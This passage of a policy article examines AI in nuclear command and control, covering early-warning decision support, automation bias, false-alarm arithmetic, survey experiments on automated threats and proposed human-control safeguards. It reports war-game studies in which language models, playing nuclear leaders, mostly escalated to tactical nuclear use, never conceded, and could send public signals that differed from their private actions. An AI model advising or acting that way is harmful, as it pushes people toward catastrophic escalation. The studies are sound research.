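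Alex Wellerstein, an expert on nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, was less worried. He told the news site 404 Media, in comments quoted by Futurism, that Cotton was clearly describing systems that "analyze and give information, not launch missiles". He added that if people took the general at his word, they could disregard the more common fear of an AI making targeting decisions. Futurism still found it disconcerting that AI might influence a launch decision, and cited war games in which Stanford researchers had found OpenAI's language model GPT-4 strangely eager to use nuclear weapons.

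In the same speech, Cotton said AI superiority would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit, quoted those words in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He warned that if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, a country could mistake a cyberattack on its conventional operations for an attack on its nuclear arsenal. Keeping a person in charge of launch would not prevent that mistake, because the person could make it too.

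The wider debate is about AI in nuclear command generally, and most of it is not a response to Cotton.

### The case for decision support

Faster sorting of data is the most straightforward benefit. Agahi suggests that, besides classifying missile tracks, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that more accurate warning would also mean fewer missed attacks.

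Supporters also hope AI will give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists this as a possible stabilizing effect of AI in early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an essay on the policy website New Paradigms Forum, goes further and argues that a decision tool could estimate the military effect and civilian harm of each alternative, which a president with a handful of minutes cannot weigh carefully today. The essay concedes that he might still choose worse than he would with many human advisers and hours or days to think. The argument is strong when the comparison is with the few minutes he would actually have.

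A third hope is that AI will help planners foresee escalation. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might grow. Strategists have to anticipate an adversary's response in situations with almost no precedent. But the lack of precedent also makes such a tool hard to trust, because developers have little real data on nuclear war to train it on or test it against. A planner could reasonably use a model to find moves the staff had overlooked, but would have much less reason to rely on its prediction of the enemy's move.

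AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the worry about AI is misplaced, because armed forces are spending billions on AI for other purposes but not using it for nuclear decisions, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up control. This argument is plausible for the launch decision itself, but less reassuring about the information behind it. According to Kimball, Correll told the House in writing in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast streams of data.

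### How a person can approve a machine's mistake

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in September 2026 that the most consequential risks may not come from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. He was more concerned about AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", according to *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*.

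AI could also shape the choices a commander sees. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of commanders under pressure receiving "algorithm-generated menus of response options". A commander with such a menu still makes a real choice, but if the software omits the option of waiting for better evidence, someone in the room has to think of it.

Automation bias makes both problems worse, and a system's good record can strengthen that bias. An officer who overrules a usually reliable system also takes a personal risk, while one who follows it can cite its output to justify the decision.

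On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that an American nuclear strike was on its way. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report the warning up the chain. Someone else might have reported it, which could have led the Soviet leadership to order retaliation immediately.

A rule that covered only the launch decision would not have required a human in his position. Still, one success does not show how often officers are right, and a skeptical officer could also dismiss a real attack.

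The Soviet Union also had advisory software, a program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the resulting bias contributed to another scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN could not launch anything, but it could still do harm by making people's fears look like a computer's finding.

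The US military used AI to help identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, a conventional war. Agahi warns about relying on assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, citing a strike that hit a school in Minab on February 28 and killed over 150 people, at least 123 of them children. However, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) links a deadly missile strike in Iran to outdated intelligence rather than AI error. If this was the same strike, it is a good reason to check how old the data are, though poor evidence that AI misjudges targets.

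### What a second alarm is worth

Doubting a single alarm can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack.

Over 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so the chance that any one alarm signals a real attack is about 1%. Although the system is very accurate, false alarms far outnumber real ones because attacks are so rare.

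A second sensor with the same error rates that fails independently of the first would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. If both sensors give an alarm, the chance of attack is therefore about 91%. This is why US analysts want infrared and radar to agree.

But if the second alarm comes from a program that reads the first sensor's data, the program will repeat every false alarm. The chance of attack then stays at 1%, even though the officer sees two warnings. Software that merges many sources into one picture can hide the fact that the warnings share a source, unless it shows where each piece of evidence came from.

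The starting estimate matters just as much. If a political crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would imply about a 50% chance of attack. An officer who knows the political situation can supply that context, which Agahi says AI systems may lack. But a tool like VRYAN could raise the estimate without good reason.

The same arithmetic also supports using AI. If the chance of an attack is still 1 in 100,000, a classifier that cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 without missing more attacks would raise the chance that an alarm is real from about 1% to about 9%.

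### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

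On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, and their choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had acted that this was an accident.

Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

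GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This matters for Cotton's hope of getting options in a couple of minutes, because a model that seems cautious in an unhurried test might advise differently under a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

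The sample is also small, since each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. Models released since could behave differently. No people played the same games, so the results do not show that human leaders would have been more restrained. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

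The games did not test NC3. The models read written scenarios rather than sensor data, and they chose the actions themselves, which Cotton ruled out. No officers checked their reasoning, and no president could reject it. A closer test would give duty officers decision-support software, plant an error in the data and count how often they caught it.

### Would automation make a threat more believable?

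Schwartz and Horowitz studied a reason a government might want to remove the person. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so the other side may not believe the threat. Fear of retaliation would not stop a machine set to launch automatically. Switching it on would commit the government to its threat, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

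Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They recruited 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024 and 117 members of Parliament that October. Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning to NATO to stay out. Members of the public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, either one under President Putin's control or one that an AI system would carry out automatically. The MPs read both.

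In the first experiment, people who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. They also put the chance of an accident over 13 points higher. In the second experiment, which used milder wording, people again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

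The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, which is no meaningful difference. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the researchers' later article on the experiments, says automated threats were more credible but does not separate the MPs from the public.

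The survey respondents all came from one country and were answering questions about an imagined crisis, without being able to consult advisers or gather more information. The scenario also told them that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic system was on, which a real government might struggle to establish. Like Payne's games, the surveys involved no working NC3 system, and they tested automated launch rather than advice to a human decision-maker. They do suggest that a leader could be tempted to break a promise of human control, so it matters whether other countries could detect a broken promise.

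### Making human control operational

The United States has pledged to keep humans involved in more than the launch decision. Kimball notes that its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty repeated the pledge to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, whereas the 2024 law he quotes mentions only executing them. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and says the major nuclear states have not held sustained talks on how to put it into practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

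Kimball's proposals are the most specific. Two other 2026 proposals come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*. The last column of the table is an inference from what each measure involves.

| Source | Requirement | Step affected | Possible check |
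|---|---|---|---|
| Kimball | Physically separate AI warning tools from launch authority | Between warning and launch | Inspect the connections, with access to secret systems |
| Kimball | Keep AI out of target selection, including during a war | Planning and response options | Audit planning software and records; almost impossible from outside |
| Kimball | Report AI uses and safeguards to an international expert group | Any step a government reports | Experts question the reports |
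| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Carry out AI-informed fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state | Nuclear systems generally | Each government confirms its review; findings probably stay secret |
| Rome Declaration | Lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launching on warning | Time for assessment and the leader's decision | Observe some changes in the forces; war plans stay hidden |

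Physical separation is the easiest of these to define, but it would not remove the main objection, because a warning tool with no connection to the weapons can still mislead the president. The ban on AI target selection would address the problem of software drawing up the options, though another country would find it very hard to check. Moving away from launching on warning would give people time to question the software's output, but it would not limit AI at all.

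An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. This would force governments to consider errors that a human fails to catch, but showing that a system met the limit would be difficult. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 a year, testers would need about 300,000 years of operation without an accident to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the system met it. They would have to rely on calculations, which depend on assumptions about matters such as whether two sensors can fail together.

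Verification between countries is the weakest point. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments may be unable to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), however, suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than others in either field. The University of Pennsylvania institute is starting a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept.

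### The cost of strict limits

Supporters of AI can reply that strict limits would mean losing useful warning or analysis. Banning software that spots faulty sensors could leave officers with more false alarms, and requiring officers to examine every raw signal themselves could use up much of the half hour before a missile arrived. AI also has uses far from any launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, although it gives priority to preventing catastrophe and preserving human judgment.

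This reply works well against a general ban on AI but less well against Kimball's proposals. He would allow AI to assist with warning as long as it had no physical connection to launch authority, so officers could still benefit from better detection.

The drawback of his ban on AI target selection is that planners could not use such software to match weapons to targets and produce a new option within minutes. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review expected the most plausible scenarios to leave time for full deliberation, and in those cases planners could do the work themselves. If missiles were already in the air, the president would probably have to choose from plans that people had written in advance, much as he would today.
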